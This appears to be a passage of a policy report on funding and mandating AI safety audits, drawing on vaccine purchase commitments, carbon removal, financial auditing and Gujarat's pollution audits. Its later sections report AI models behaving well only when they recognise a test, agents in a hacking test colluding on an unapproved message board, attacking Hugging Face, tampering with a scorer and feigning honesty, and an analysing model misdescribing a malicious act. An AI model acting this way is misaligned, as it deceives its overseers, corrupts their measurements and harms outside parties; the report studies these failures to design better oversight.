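The first commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine already existed, but it was expensive and covered the strains common in rich countries. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards buying one suited to developing countries.

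Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the scheme, explain its economics in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). A company has to build a factory before it can sell vaccine, and once the factory exists, buyers can bargain the price too low for the company to recover its investment. A company that foresees this builds too small a factory, or none. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and the scheme is meant to solve it with a binding promise made before construction begins.

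The promise applied only to vaccines that met a fixed written profile. An independent committee checked each one, according to *How it works* by Gavi, the international alliance that ran the scheme. A company whose vaccine passed had to supply a share of the target of 200 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it received the same share of the $1.5 billion as a top-up on its early doses.

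In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year. That was 15% of the target, so each company was due $225 million from the fund. This covered a subsidy of $3.50 a dose on about 64 million doses, roughly the first fifth of the 300 million in each contract. A company received $7.00 for each of these early doses and at most $3.50 for the rest, or $4.25 on average. Tying the money to promised capacity was important because, under a simple subsidy per dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

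By 2016, annual supply exceeded 160 million doses, and by 2020 the vaccines had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many of those lives the commitment itself saved. Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

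Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an evaluation that Gavi's secretariat commissioned, also credits the commitment with increasing supply and uptake, but warns against attributing the whole increase to it. By March 2015 Gavi had spent $851 million from the fund and a further $1.18 billion of other money on the same vaccines.

The critics mostly object to the price and to who received the money. In *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières calculates that Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, was awarded 5% in 2020. The donors had set the price without knowing what the vaccine cost to make. Shortages between 2012 and 2014 also delayed its introduction in 23 countries.

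Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little would have been far worse than offering too much. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less. The shortages came partly from a decision by UNICEF, which handled the purchasing, to deliberately hold back some of the contracts for a future third supplier. Boston Consulting Group thinks GSK and Pfizer expanded less as a result.

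The effect on research is less disputed. Boston Consulting Group found that the commitment had "very little influence" on research, because the GSK and Pfizer vaccines were already in advanced development when the donors chose their target. The Serum Institute's vaccine did not qualify until 2019 and also needed research grants. *Progress, impacts and lessons from market shaping in the past decade*, a systematic review, reports insufficient evidence that the commitment accelerated research, but it relies on an external evaluation rather than its own test.

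Prices did fall. UNICEF's *Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine* (2024) lists long-run prices for Gavi's countries of $1.50 to $3.30 a dose, depending on the supplier and the size of the vial. The drop is weak evidence of a learning curve, because bargaining and a third competitor could have lowered prices without making production cheaper, and the companies keep their costs secret. The case for copying the scheme is strongest where a product nearly exists and only the capacity to supply it widely is missing.

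### Carbon removal, where prices have barely moved

Frontier, a group of corporate buyers, applied the model to a less mature technology. In 2022 it promised to buy $1 billion of permanent carbon removal, in which carbon dioxide is taken out of the air and stored for centuries or longer. It has since raised the total to $1.8 billion, from buyers that include Stripe, Google and Anthropic (*$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*, 2026). There are more than 20 competing methods, and no single written profile could cover them all, so Frontier relies heavily on its own judgement and has vetted over 500 companies.

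The commitment has helped an industry form. Frontier counts about a dozen companies in 2022 and hundreds now, along with new independent registries that verify removal. Deliveries have been slower. Frontier's *Progress* shows $679 million contracted by October 2026 for 1.84 million tons, of which suppliers had delivered about 92,000 tons, or 5%.

Those contracts average about $370 a ton. The ones signed since November 2025 average about $415, up from $363 for the earlier ones. A change in the mix of methods may explain the rise. Frontier's *Purchasing perspectives* gives an average of $715 a ton for direct air capture, in which machines filter carbon dioxide from ordinary air. If every other method cost $330 and direct air capture grew from a tenth of purchases to a fifth, the average would rise from about $369 to $407 without any supplier changing its price.

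*Carbon dioxide removal prices and the challenge of emissions trading system integration* (Meissner, Burke and Taschini, 2026) estimated an expected learning rate of only 1% for the wider market. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price by less than 10%, compared with 89% at solar's rate. The estimated rate was 8% for power plants that burn plant matter and capture the carbon, and negative for direct air capture.

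These are contract prices for future delivery, and most contracts in the data do not disclose a price. Meissner and Burke add in a commentary that companies may have made their first sales below cost, in which case later increases partly correct prices that were too low. Suppliers had delivered only 1.2% of the contracted volume by the end of 2025, so they had little practice to learn from. There is little sign so far that purchase commitments have made carbon removal cheaper, but it is too early to conclude that they cannot.

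The market also depends heavily on Microsoft, which accounts for about 90% of all contracted volume and paused new purchases in 2026. Frontier now favours projects in places where public policy is likely to take over as the source of demand. If a philanthropist bought AI safety tests, the market for them would face the same problem as those for carbon removal and scrubbers. Demand would end when the philanthropist stopped paying unless developers had their own reasons to buy the tests.

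### Proposals for AI safety

In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), law professor Arbel argues for rewarding AI companies for safety while American politics is hostile to mandates. Arbel expects the rewards to improve safety methods and so make a later mandate more effective. One proposal is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for working on rare diseases. Leading AI developers have plenty of money, so the credit is meant to influence which project they give their next team of engineers.

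Arbel accepts that safety research is hard to distinguish from work that simply makes models more capable, but doubts that companies would devise elaborate schemes to exploit a modest subsidy. A developer might not need such a scheme, because it could claim the credit for reliability work it had already planned, much of which would plausibly qualify. The boundary is clearer for drugs because a regulator can count how many people have a disease.

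Arbel would also give customers a tax credit, perhaps 10%, for using AI services with a safety certificate. At that rate, customers of a developer with $1 billion in eligible sales would save $100 million a year, while the labour for eight frontier audits would cost about $2.9 million on the assumptions used earlier. A government that mainly wanted more tests could therefore buy them for much less than the credit would cost. The credit would also give developers a strong reason to obtain the certificate by any means available.

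The certificate would cover resistance to attack, resistance to deceptive behaviour, interpretable reasoning and safeguards against misuse. FAR.AI's standard attacks could already test parts of resistance to attack and safeguards against misuse. Nobody has a comparable test for resistance to deceptive behaviour or interpretable reasoning.

Arbel also suggests preference in government purchasing, a presidential medal and a public leaderboard for safety. Arbel considers prestige hard to fake, but this seems doubtful for a leaderboard, since developers can tune a model to the tests that determine its rank.

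Writers on AI safety forums have proposed paying for results on a larger scale. They expect new AI fortunes to fund more grants than the field's few grantmakers can assess. Their suggestions include a prize of more than $100 million, smaller bounties for specific findings, and a purchase commitment for auditing and interpretability tools. The table shows what a funder would have to check before paying under each kind of scheme.

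| Proposal | What triggers payment | Could a funder write the standard now? |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for safety research | Spending on qualifying research | Only loosely |
| Tax credit for using certified AI | A safety certificate | For known attacks, but not for honesty |
| Bounty for checking a published finding | An independent team repeats the experiment | Yes |
| Prize for making model theft less likely | Forecasters' estimate of the risk | Only as a panel's opinion |
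| Purchase commitment for auditing software | The tool passes a set test | Perhaps, for a narrow task |

CGD's list of proposed schemes shows how much easier this is in other fields. It contains $10 billion to $12 billion of prizes and commitments for vaccines, diagnostic tests, water sensors and similar products, but nothing for AI safety, even though CGD hopes people who made fortunes from AI will fund it.

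### A draft specification

Software that reads agents' transcripts is a good candidate for a purchase commitment, because early versions exist and auditors need the same job done repeatedly. A first draft might require the following:

- The tool reads the record of an agent's work and flags any run in which the agent cheated on its task, disabled monitoring or hid what it had done.
- An independent laboratory tests the tool on 1,000 secret transcripts, half of them with planted faults. The tool must catch at least 90% of the faults and wrongly flag no more than 2% of the clean transcripts.
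- The supplier charges at most $1 per transcript for three years, and the funder adds $1 for each of the first 10 million.
- Every six months, the laboratory repeats the test with transcripts from newly released models.

The maximum subsidy is $10 million. The draft specifies in advance what a supplier has to achieve, unlike an order to "use interpretability methods", but it has several weaknesses.

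A tool could pass and still be of little use. Suppose one real transcript in a thousand contains a fault. Out of 100,000 transcripts, the tool would find 90 of the 100 faults and wrongly flag about 2,000 clean transcripts. If a person spent 20 minutes checking each flag, at METR's rate of $150 an hour, the review would cost about $104,000, more than the $100,000 the buyer paid for the software. If the buyer allowed only one false alarm per thousand clean transcripts, the review would cost about $9,500, but the tool would be harder to build.

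Suppliers could also pass by luck. A tool that catches 88% of faults on average has about a one-in-ten chance of reaching a 90% pass mark on a test of 500 examples. If its supplier can enter five times, with new examples each time, the chance of passing at least once is about 40%. The contract should limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark for repeat entrants.

The subsidy creates an incentive for fake sales. A friendly buyer could submit millions of worthless transcripts. If each costs 30 cents to process, the supplier could secretly refund the buyer's dollar, collect the funder's dollar and keep 70 cents. Kremer and colleagues recommend that buyers pay part of the price when a product is still far off, to avoid wasting money on products that meet the specification but that buyers don't need. This works only if buyers really pay their share, so the funder would have to audit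 sales and limit the subsidy for any one buyer.

Planted faults may share a recognisable style, and suppliers will then train their tools to spot that style. Suppliers would also have no reason to make their tools look for a fourth kind of misconduct. Companies with a nearly finished product may lobby for a specification that suits it, as Kremer and colleagues warn can happen with vaccines.

The six-monthly test creates a more basic difficulty. A purchase commitment works because the funder cannot change the terms after the supplier has invested, but an AI test has to change as models do. If the funder could toughen the standard, it could refuse to pay for a tool that met the original one, which brings back the hold-up problem. The contract could fix the method for choosing new transcripts and have the independent laboratory choose them. Suppliers would still bear the risk that the next generation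 of models behaves unexpectedly, and would ask for a higher price to cover it.

### When to pay for the research instead

Nemet found a steep fall in important patents during California's wind power boom in the 1980s, and suggests several reasons for it. The industry settled quickly on one basic design, which left little room for radically different ones. Investors also doubted that the policies would last long enough to reward slow research, and public research funding was falling.

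The cuts in research funding make the case harder to interpret, because they could account for much of the decline by themselves. Demand may not have discouraged invention, but it did not replace the missing research money. A large commitment to buy today's transcript readers could have a similar result if it drew engineers and donors away from methods that might eventually work better.

Paying only for success can cost a funder as much as a grant, or more. Suppose a new interpretability method costs $5 million to attempt and has a one-in-four chance of working. A grant costs $5 million whether or not the method works. A prize must be $20 million for a team to break even on average, so the funder's expected cost is also $5 million. If investors insist on twice that return because of the risk, the prize must be $40 million and the expected cost rises to $10 million. The prize may still be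 worth it when many unknown teams might succeed, but a university group without $5 million to spend in advance cannot compete for it.

Grants also suit work that everyone can copy, because companies have too little reason to pay for it themselves. The evidence for subsidising purchases on similar grounds is less consistent. *Innovation Market Failures and the Design of New Climate Policy Instruments* (Armitage, Bakhtian and Jaffe, 2023) cites one study that found large savings from companies learning from one another in offshore wind, and another that found very little such learning in solar installation. Companies probably learn little from one another's confidential audits too, whereas a published method for reading a model's internal activity can help every developer.

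Direct funding is therefore the better choice for most interpretability research today, and for any test whose designers cannot yet say what a correct result would look like. It is also better when a tool would have only a few buyers, since a volume guarantee does little in a market of eight developers. Purchase commitments become more attractive once there is a working prototype that many evaluators would use at a lower price. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) similarly finds that the best design depends heavily on how far a product has developed.

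The first grant for transcript readers should probably pay for the secret test set. It would cost far less than a large purchase commitment, and building it would show whether experts can agree on which transcripts contain a fault. If they cannot, a funder has no fair way to decide which tools to pay for.

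## How compliance becomes box-ticking, and what prevents it

A developer that wants an audit to find faults will complain if the auditor misses them, but one that is paying for a certificate the law requires may prefer an auditor who misses them. It often cannot judge how thorough the audit was, and doesn't need to, because a careless auditor's certificate satisfies the law as well as a careful one's. Auditors then compete on price and learn from experience which work they can leave out. Popp found something similar in scrubbers, which became cheaper to run but hardly more effective while the law required a fixed rate of removal.

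### When a cheaper audit costs more

On the earlier figures, a frontier audit takes 2,400 hours of labour, which costs $360,000. Suppose half the hours go into interviews and document review, which reveal one serious fault, and the other half into expert attacks on the model, which reveal three more. One auditor halves the price by leaving out the attacks, while another halves it by using software that does all the same work in half the time.

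| | Full audit | Attacks left out | Same work, partly automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $360,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Serious faults found | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Price per fault found | $90,000 | $180,000 | $45,000 |
| Developer's total cost, if each reported fault brings $50,000 of repairs and delay | $560,000 | $230,000 | $380,000 |

A developer that only wants the certificate will choose the audit without attacks, which has the lowest price but the highest cost per fault found. If the developer had to pay $500,000 for the harm from each fault left in the model, that audit would cost it $1.73 million in total, and it would choose the automated audit instead.

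Both savings would look the same on a learning curve. If auditors did eight audits a year and the price of an audit halved between the end of the first year and the end of the fifth, the apparent learning rate would be 26% in either case, higher than that of solar panels.

The certificate would also become less informative. Suppose one model in ten has a fault serious enough to stop its release. A model that passes the audit has about a 2% chance of having such a fault if auditors catch 80% of them, but about an 8% chance if they catch only 20%, which is little better than the 10% chance before the audit. The public may still treat both certificates as proof of safety, in which case the weaker audit could do more harm than no audit.

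### Financial audits after Enron

Financial auditing has the longest record of this problem. The energy company Enron hired Arthur Andersen both to audit its accounts and to give it business advice. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

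Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audited and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work. It also required outside auditors to give an opinion on a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud in its accounts. Starting in late 2004, larger companies had to buy this new kind of audit, so the act is a close precedent for a law that would create sudden demand for AI audits.

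The price rose sharply at first. Across 660 manufacturing companies, the average audit fee was 86% higher in 2004 than in 2003 (Raghunandan and Rama, 2006). That fee covers the whole audit, so the cost of examining controls rose by an even larger percentage. In 2007, regulators replaced the original auditing standard with one that focused audits on the areas of greatest risk. The average yearly cost of complying with the internal-control rules, including companies' own staff time, then fell 19%, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million, according to a survey by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

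Some of this saving probably came from learning, because companies had already documented their controls and auditors had become familiar with them. But auditors also did less work under the new standard, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The evidence on quality is less encouraging. In 2010, PCAOB inspectors examined 309 audits of internal controls by eight large firms. In 46, or 15%, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The share rose to 22% the following year. Inspectors choose riskier audits, so the rate across all audits was probably lower. The board suggested that the causes included staff cuts, heavy workloads and auditors' misuse of the new risk-based approach, all of which would also have made audits cheaper.

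Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that had to correct past accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weaknesses while the errors were occurring, and that share declined over time. Hindsight makes such weaknesses look more obvious than they were. Even so, box-ticking would produce this pattern, in which both the cost of auditing controls and the share of weaknesses reported fall. An AI mandate could easily follow the same course. The first year would be expensive, regulators would relax the rules after companies complained, and nobody could tell whether the price then fell because of learning or box-ticking.

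### New York City's hiring audits

A mandate can also fail because few companies buy the audit at all. In July 2023, New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor check the software for race and gender bias every year, post the results publicly, and tell job applicants that they use it.

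In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13. Not all the others were breaking the law, because it applies only where software plays a large part in a hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore cannot tell an exempt employer from one ignoring the law, a situation the paper calls "null compliance."

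The city did not check effectively either. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes an audit in which the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies in which the responsible agency had found only one problem.

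The fines would be large enough to deter violations if employers expected to pay them. They run up to $1,500 a day after the first violation, or nearly $550,000 a year. But with a 1% chance of enforcement, the expected fine is about $5,500 a year, which may be less than the price of an audit.

Even full compliance would have limited value, because the law requires employers to publish how often the software selects people from different groups but sets no passing score. An auditor can therefore meet the requirement with a standard calculation. The calculation is cheap and repeatable, as a learning curve requires, but practice at it would not make anyone better at finding other kinds of unfairness.

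The laws for frontier developers avoid one of these weaknesses because officials can verify revenue and the computing used in training more easily than how much a manager relied on a piece of software. The laws would still need an agency with the staff to check what companies file.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that governments can prevent box-ticking comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported them to the regulator. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

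According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, the trial covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for the new system, and the rest continued as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
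- An independent agency revisited a random sample of plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the measurements at the same places. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also polluted modestly less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Many auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly about the plants in the new one. They already knew how to measure pollution, so more training or experience would not have fixed the old system.

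Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the results cannot show how much each part contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might get much less. The back-checks also depended on a physical quantity that two teams could measure in the same way. Some parts of an AI audit are similarly repeatable, such as a fixed test that an inspector can rerun, but two expert red teams may honestly find different faults in the same model.

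Gujarat's experience still suggests that a learning curve and honest reporting need separate policies. The old system had plenty of demand, a standard product and experienced suppliers, but those suppliers had learned to report numbers just under the limit.

### Tests that models learn to pass

AI testing has these problems with auditors, and the product itself can also adapt to the test. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser and colleagues use "measurement trap" to describe what happens when people aim at a measure and it stops measuring what they care about. Schools that teach to the test are a familiar example. Gasser and colleagues argue that the problem is worse in AI because developers use test scores to train models, so a model can adapt to a test without anyone working out how to beat it.

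The simplest form of this is contamination, where test questions get into the training data, so a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. The GPT-4 Technical Report and the Llama 2 paper both report contamination in some standard tests.

A safety test may also measure the wrong thing from the start. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined dozens of models' results on general tests into one capability score per model, then checked how closely safety scores followed it. Many safety benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, mostly ranked the models by general capability. The models are now old, but the problem remains. If a law required such a test, developers would pass it more easily each year without doing any safety work, and the falling cost of compliance would look like a learning curve.

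Developers can also train a model to do well on the published tests. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and violations of privacy. Claude succeeded on all ten without making the models less capable. These improvements may well be real and cheap. But a developer could use the same method to pass a required test, and the score could not show whether the model also behaves better elsewhere.

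Models that recognise a test are harder to deal with. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* compares them to the Volkswagen cars whose software detected an emissions test and changed how the engine ran until it was over. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. METR (2026) warned in March that this might weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

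Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of real situations, recognises a share a of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Testers will then measure a failure rate of

r(1 − a)

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time, except when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is 0.1%, and testers would expect to see 3 failures in 3,000 runs instead of 30. If it recognised every test, they would see none, however many runs they did. Cheaper runs therefore help testers find rare faults, but not faults that disappear whenever the model recognises a test.

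Partly for such reasons, METR's June 2026 progress report gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave and more to what agents did in practice (METR, 2026). When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to have finished them.

### Agents that studied the scoring

In an extreme case at OpenAI in July 2026, about 1,200 agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents wrote while deciding to take part. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick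 it or tamper with it.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to get the answers. They kept going because they believed, wrongly, that the scorer would fail any agent that had clearly cheated. The threat of detection led them to put more effort into looking honest. METR also estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs in the test could not be broken in the intended way, which left many agents with no honest way to pass.

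This test told agents to hack, so they may have been unusually ready to attack the scorer. The result is still a warning for anyone who plans to automate mandatory testing. Evaluators have to protect the scoring system as well as the questions, and check that honest work can earn a pass. These steps make adequate testing more expensive and are easy to leave out of a cheap test.

The investigation also shows that an auditor can depend on a company that doesn't pay it. METR takes no payment for such work. But OpenAI's agreement with the three investigators allowed them to examine only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not whether the company's safeguards worked. Nearly all their data came from one week, although the agents had been using such message boards since May. OpenAI also supplied about $400,000 worth of computing, more than the labour cost of a whole audit in the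 earlier example.

OpenAI's own models used much of that computing to read the transcripts. The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out roughly 5% of the activity they were investigating. In one case, the analysing model described a plainly malicious act in a way the investigators judged misleading. Automated reading is the most promising way to make audits cheaper, so a mandate should probably require auditors to use at least one model from another company and to check a sample of its conclusions by hand.

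### The right conclusion for weak reasons

A certificate can hide weak safety methods, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety reports show. Anthropic argued in its August report that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims Anthropic did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

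In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on a different risk, that a model might automate research and development. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. That evidence included a small staff survey in which the company counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests.

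A scheme that recorded only pass or fail would have recorded two passes. The developer would have concluded that its methods were good enough, and other developers would have learned to copy them. The record would have omitted the useful finding that the methods would not have caught a more dangerous model. An audit law should therefore make auditors report separately on whether a conclusion is right and whether the developer's evidence supports it.

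These reviews also complicate the usual view of auditor independence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, yet Jurkovic and colleagues published their criticisms without redactions and did not change their conclusions. This is encouraging, but the developer had invited the review and the reviewer was a nonprofit with a reputation to protect. A law would bring in developers who do not want to be audited and auditors who depend on the fees.

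The terms have since changed. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team had, and kept no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, as Akinai (2026) reported on a Japanese news site. The public did not see more as a result. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions and reveal where redactions mattered, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster.

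That reason may be sound, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement. As a compromise, a second auditor under the same duty of confidentiality could read the full version and state publicly whether the conclusions follow from it.

### Remedies and their costs

Each of these failures has a plausible remedy, but none of the remedies is free.

| Failure | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train models to pass a known test | Secret tasks, replaced regularly | Writing new tasks |
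| Models recognise tests | Checks on behaviour in real use | Protecting users' privacy, reviewing many more records |
| Developers choose lenient auditors | Assigned auditors, paid from a common fund | A levy, and time for new auditors to learn a developer's systems |
| Auditors skip difficult work | Inspectors who repeat part of it | Duplicated audits |
| Auditors lose nothing by missing a fault | Liability, with compulsory insurance | Premiums and defensive paperwork |
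| Auditors gain nothing by finding a fault | Bonuses for accuracy or for verified faults | Disputes over what counts |

#### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund similar to the Gujarat model. Leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. At the $360,000 per audit assumed earlier, five companies paying $10 million each could fund more than 130 audits a year, far more than the available qualified people could carry out.

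Assigned auditors need time to learn how a new developer works. If this takes 600 hours at $150 an hour, assigning a new auditor every year adds $90,000 to each audit, or a quarter of its cost. Changing auditors every four years adds an average of $22,500 a year, but gives the auditor and developer longer to become friendly. Koivula and Tlaie favour rotation after a set period, as the United Kingdom requires for the auditors of listed companies. Rotation would also help spread good methods between developers.

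A fixed fee weakens the pressure to cut prices. An auditor that finds a faster way to do the same work keeps the saving until the fund lowers the fee. If the fund lowers the fee as soon as anyone becomes more efficient, auditors have little reason to improve, which is another form of the ratchet effect. The fund could set fees for three years at a time, so that auditors keep their savings until the end of each period and the fund then benefits from a lower fee.

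Testers can depend on AI companies for more than payment. Many of the best testers come from these companies and may own shares in them that they cannot yet sell, or may hope to work there later. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that standard contracts stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Waiting periods would shrink an already small pool of experts and so raise prices in the early years of a mandate.

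#### Checking the auditors

Brundage and colleagues also call for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. There is some evidence that inspections work. DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that when PCAOB inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's internal-control audits, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions, particularly to clients whose accounts contained errors. The firm's fees also rose, as we would expect if it had been doing too little work.

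An auditor that skips work will weigh what it saves against the chance of getting caught. Honest work pays if

q · L > g

where g is the saving from skipping the work, q is the chance that inspectors discover it, and L is the penalty. Leaving out the attacks in the earlier example saves $180,000. If inspectors discover this in one case out of four, the penalty has to exceed $720,000. For an auditor with a 20% profit margin on one $360,000 audit a year, that equals ten years of profit, so even the loss of accreditation would only just be enough.

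Inspections on this scale would be affordable. If inspectors repeated the harder half of two of each year's eight audits, they would spend $360,000, which would add $45,000, or 12.5%, to the cost of each audit.

Inspectors could also plant known faults, which Gujarat's regulator could not do. Suppose they hide 20 faults across several audits and require an auditor to find at least 12. An auditor who catches 80% of such faults on average would pass 99% of the time, while one who catches 40% would pass only about 6% of the time. With eight audits a year, collecting enough results on each auditor would take some time, and developers would have to help plant the faults. But inspectors would get a regular measure of how many faults auditors find, which would give them a learning curve that auditors could not produce by box-ticking.

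#### Liability and payment for faults

Courts could make auditors pay for harm that a competent audit would have prevented. But the worst harms are far larger than any auditor's assets. Suppose leaving out the attacks creates a 1% chance that a fault causes $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million, but an auditor with $10 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100,000, which is less than the $180,000 it saves by leaving them out. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers inspected auditors and charged the careless ones more, but insurers have little data on rare disasters to base their prices on.

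Koivula and Tlaie would place liability on developers, who have more money and control the model. They also suggest lower insurance premiums for developers that undergo credible assessments. Liability directly addresses the cause of box-ticking, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents wants an audit that finds faults. Koivula and Tlaie concede that some AI risks are hard to insure because they are global and systemic. Liability therefore works best for ordinary harms that victims can trace, which may be the harms for which the market least needs a mandate.

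Payment by results gives auditors a reason to look harder. In the earlier example, the attacks cost $180,000 and reveal three more faults, so a bonus of more than $60,000 for each verified fault would make the attacks worthwhile. But auditors would then exaggerate small faults, save some for next year, and avoid developers with good safeguards. The scheme would also pay least for a long search that finds nothing, even though that result is valuable information about a safe model. Gujarat's bonus was better designed because it rewarded accurate readings, whether the plant had passed or failed. AI auditors could earn a bonus for finding planted faults, which would reward skill even when the developer's own model has no serious faults.

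#### Changing the tests without losing the experience

Keeping test questions secret prevents a developer from training on them, and it also helps an evaluator detect training on public questions. An evaluator can give a model 100 public tasks and 100 secret ones of equal difficulty. If the model solves 90% of the public tasks and 60% of the secret ones, the developer has probably trained it on the public tasks or very similar ones. With this many tasks, chance could easily produce a five-point gap, but not a thirty-point gap.

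A secret test becomes less secret with each use, because the developer may be able to record the tasks when the evaluator runs them on its model. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recommends that every major evaluation framework carry a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. Warning signs include scores that suddenly approach the maximum, leading models that all score about the same, and gains on the test that do not appear in real use. This last sign is hard to check at present. A 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cited in *Issues in Science and Technology*, found that methods for monitoring AI systems after release were still far less developed than methods for testing them before release.

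Regularly replacing tests slows the learning curve. In the earlier example of an industry that started with 100 evaluations and did 100 more every year, costs fell by 59% in fifteen years at a learning rate of 20%. Suppose instead that new tests make half of all past experience useless each year. The industry's useful experience then levels off at 200 evaluations, only twice where it started, and its costs never fall by more than 20%. If only a tenth of past experience becomes useless each year, useful experience levels off at 1,000 evaluations and costs can fall by as much as 52%.

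A regulator can therefore keep much of the learning by changing only the parts of a test that a developer could prepare for in advance. The questions, planted faults and scenario details have to change, but the software, transcript format and rules for review and reporting can stay the same for years. Evaluators would then improve at writing and running new tests of a familiar kind, which is the skill a regulator needs. They could also publish retired tasks, which would let outsiders judge how good the tests had been and give new evaluators real examples to practise on.

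## Whether to mandate now or wait for cheaper tools

A government that fears box-ticking may prefer to wait until testing tools are better and cheaper before requiring companies to use them. With scrubbers, the law instead made power companies buy the equipment before it was cheap. Steinhardt gives methane as an example of tools coming first. Oil and gas companies leaked large amounts of it until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space, and the European Union then required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. Regulators could write that rule because they already had a practical way to check compliance, but somebody had to pay for the satellites before the rule existed.

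In AI, the case for waiting is stronger in one respect, because the regulated product may end up doing much of the checking.

### Automated compliance

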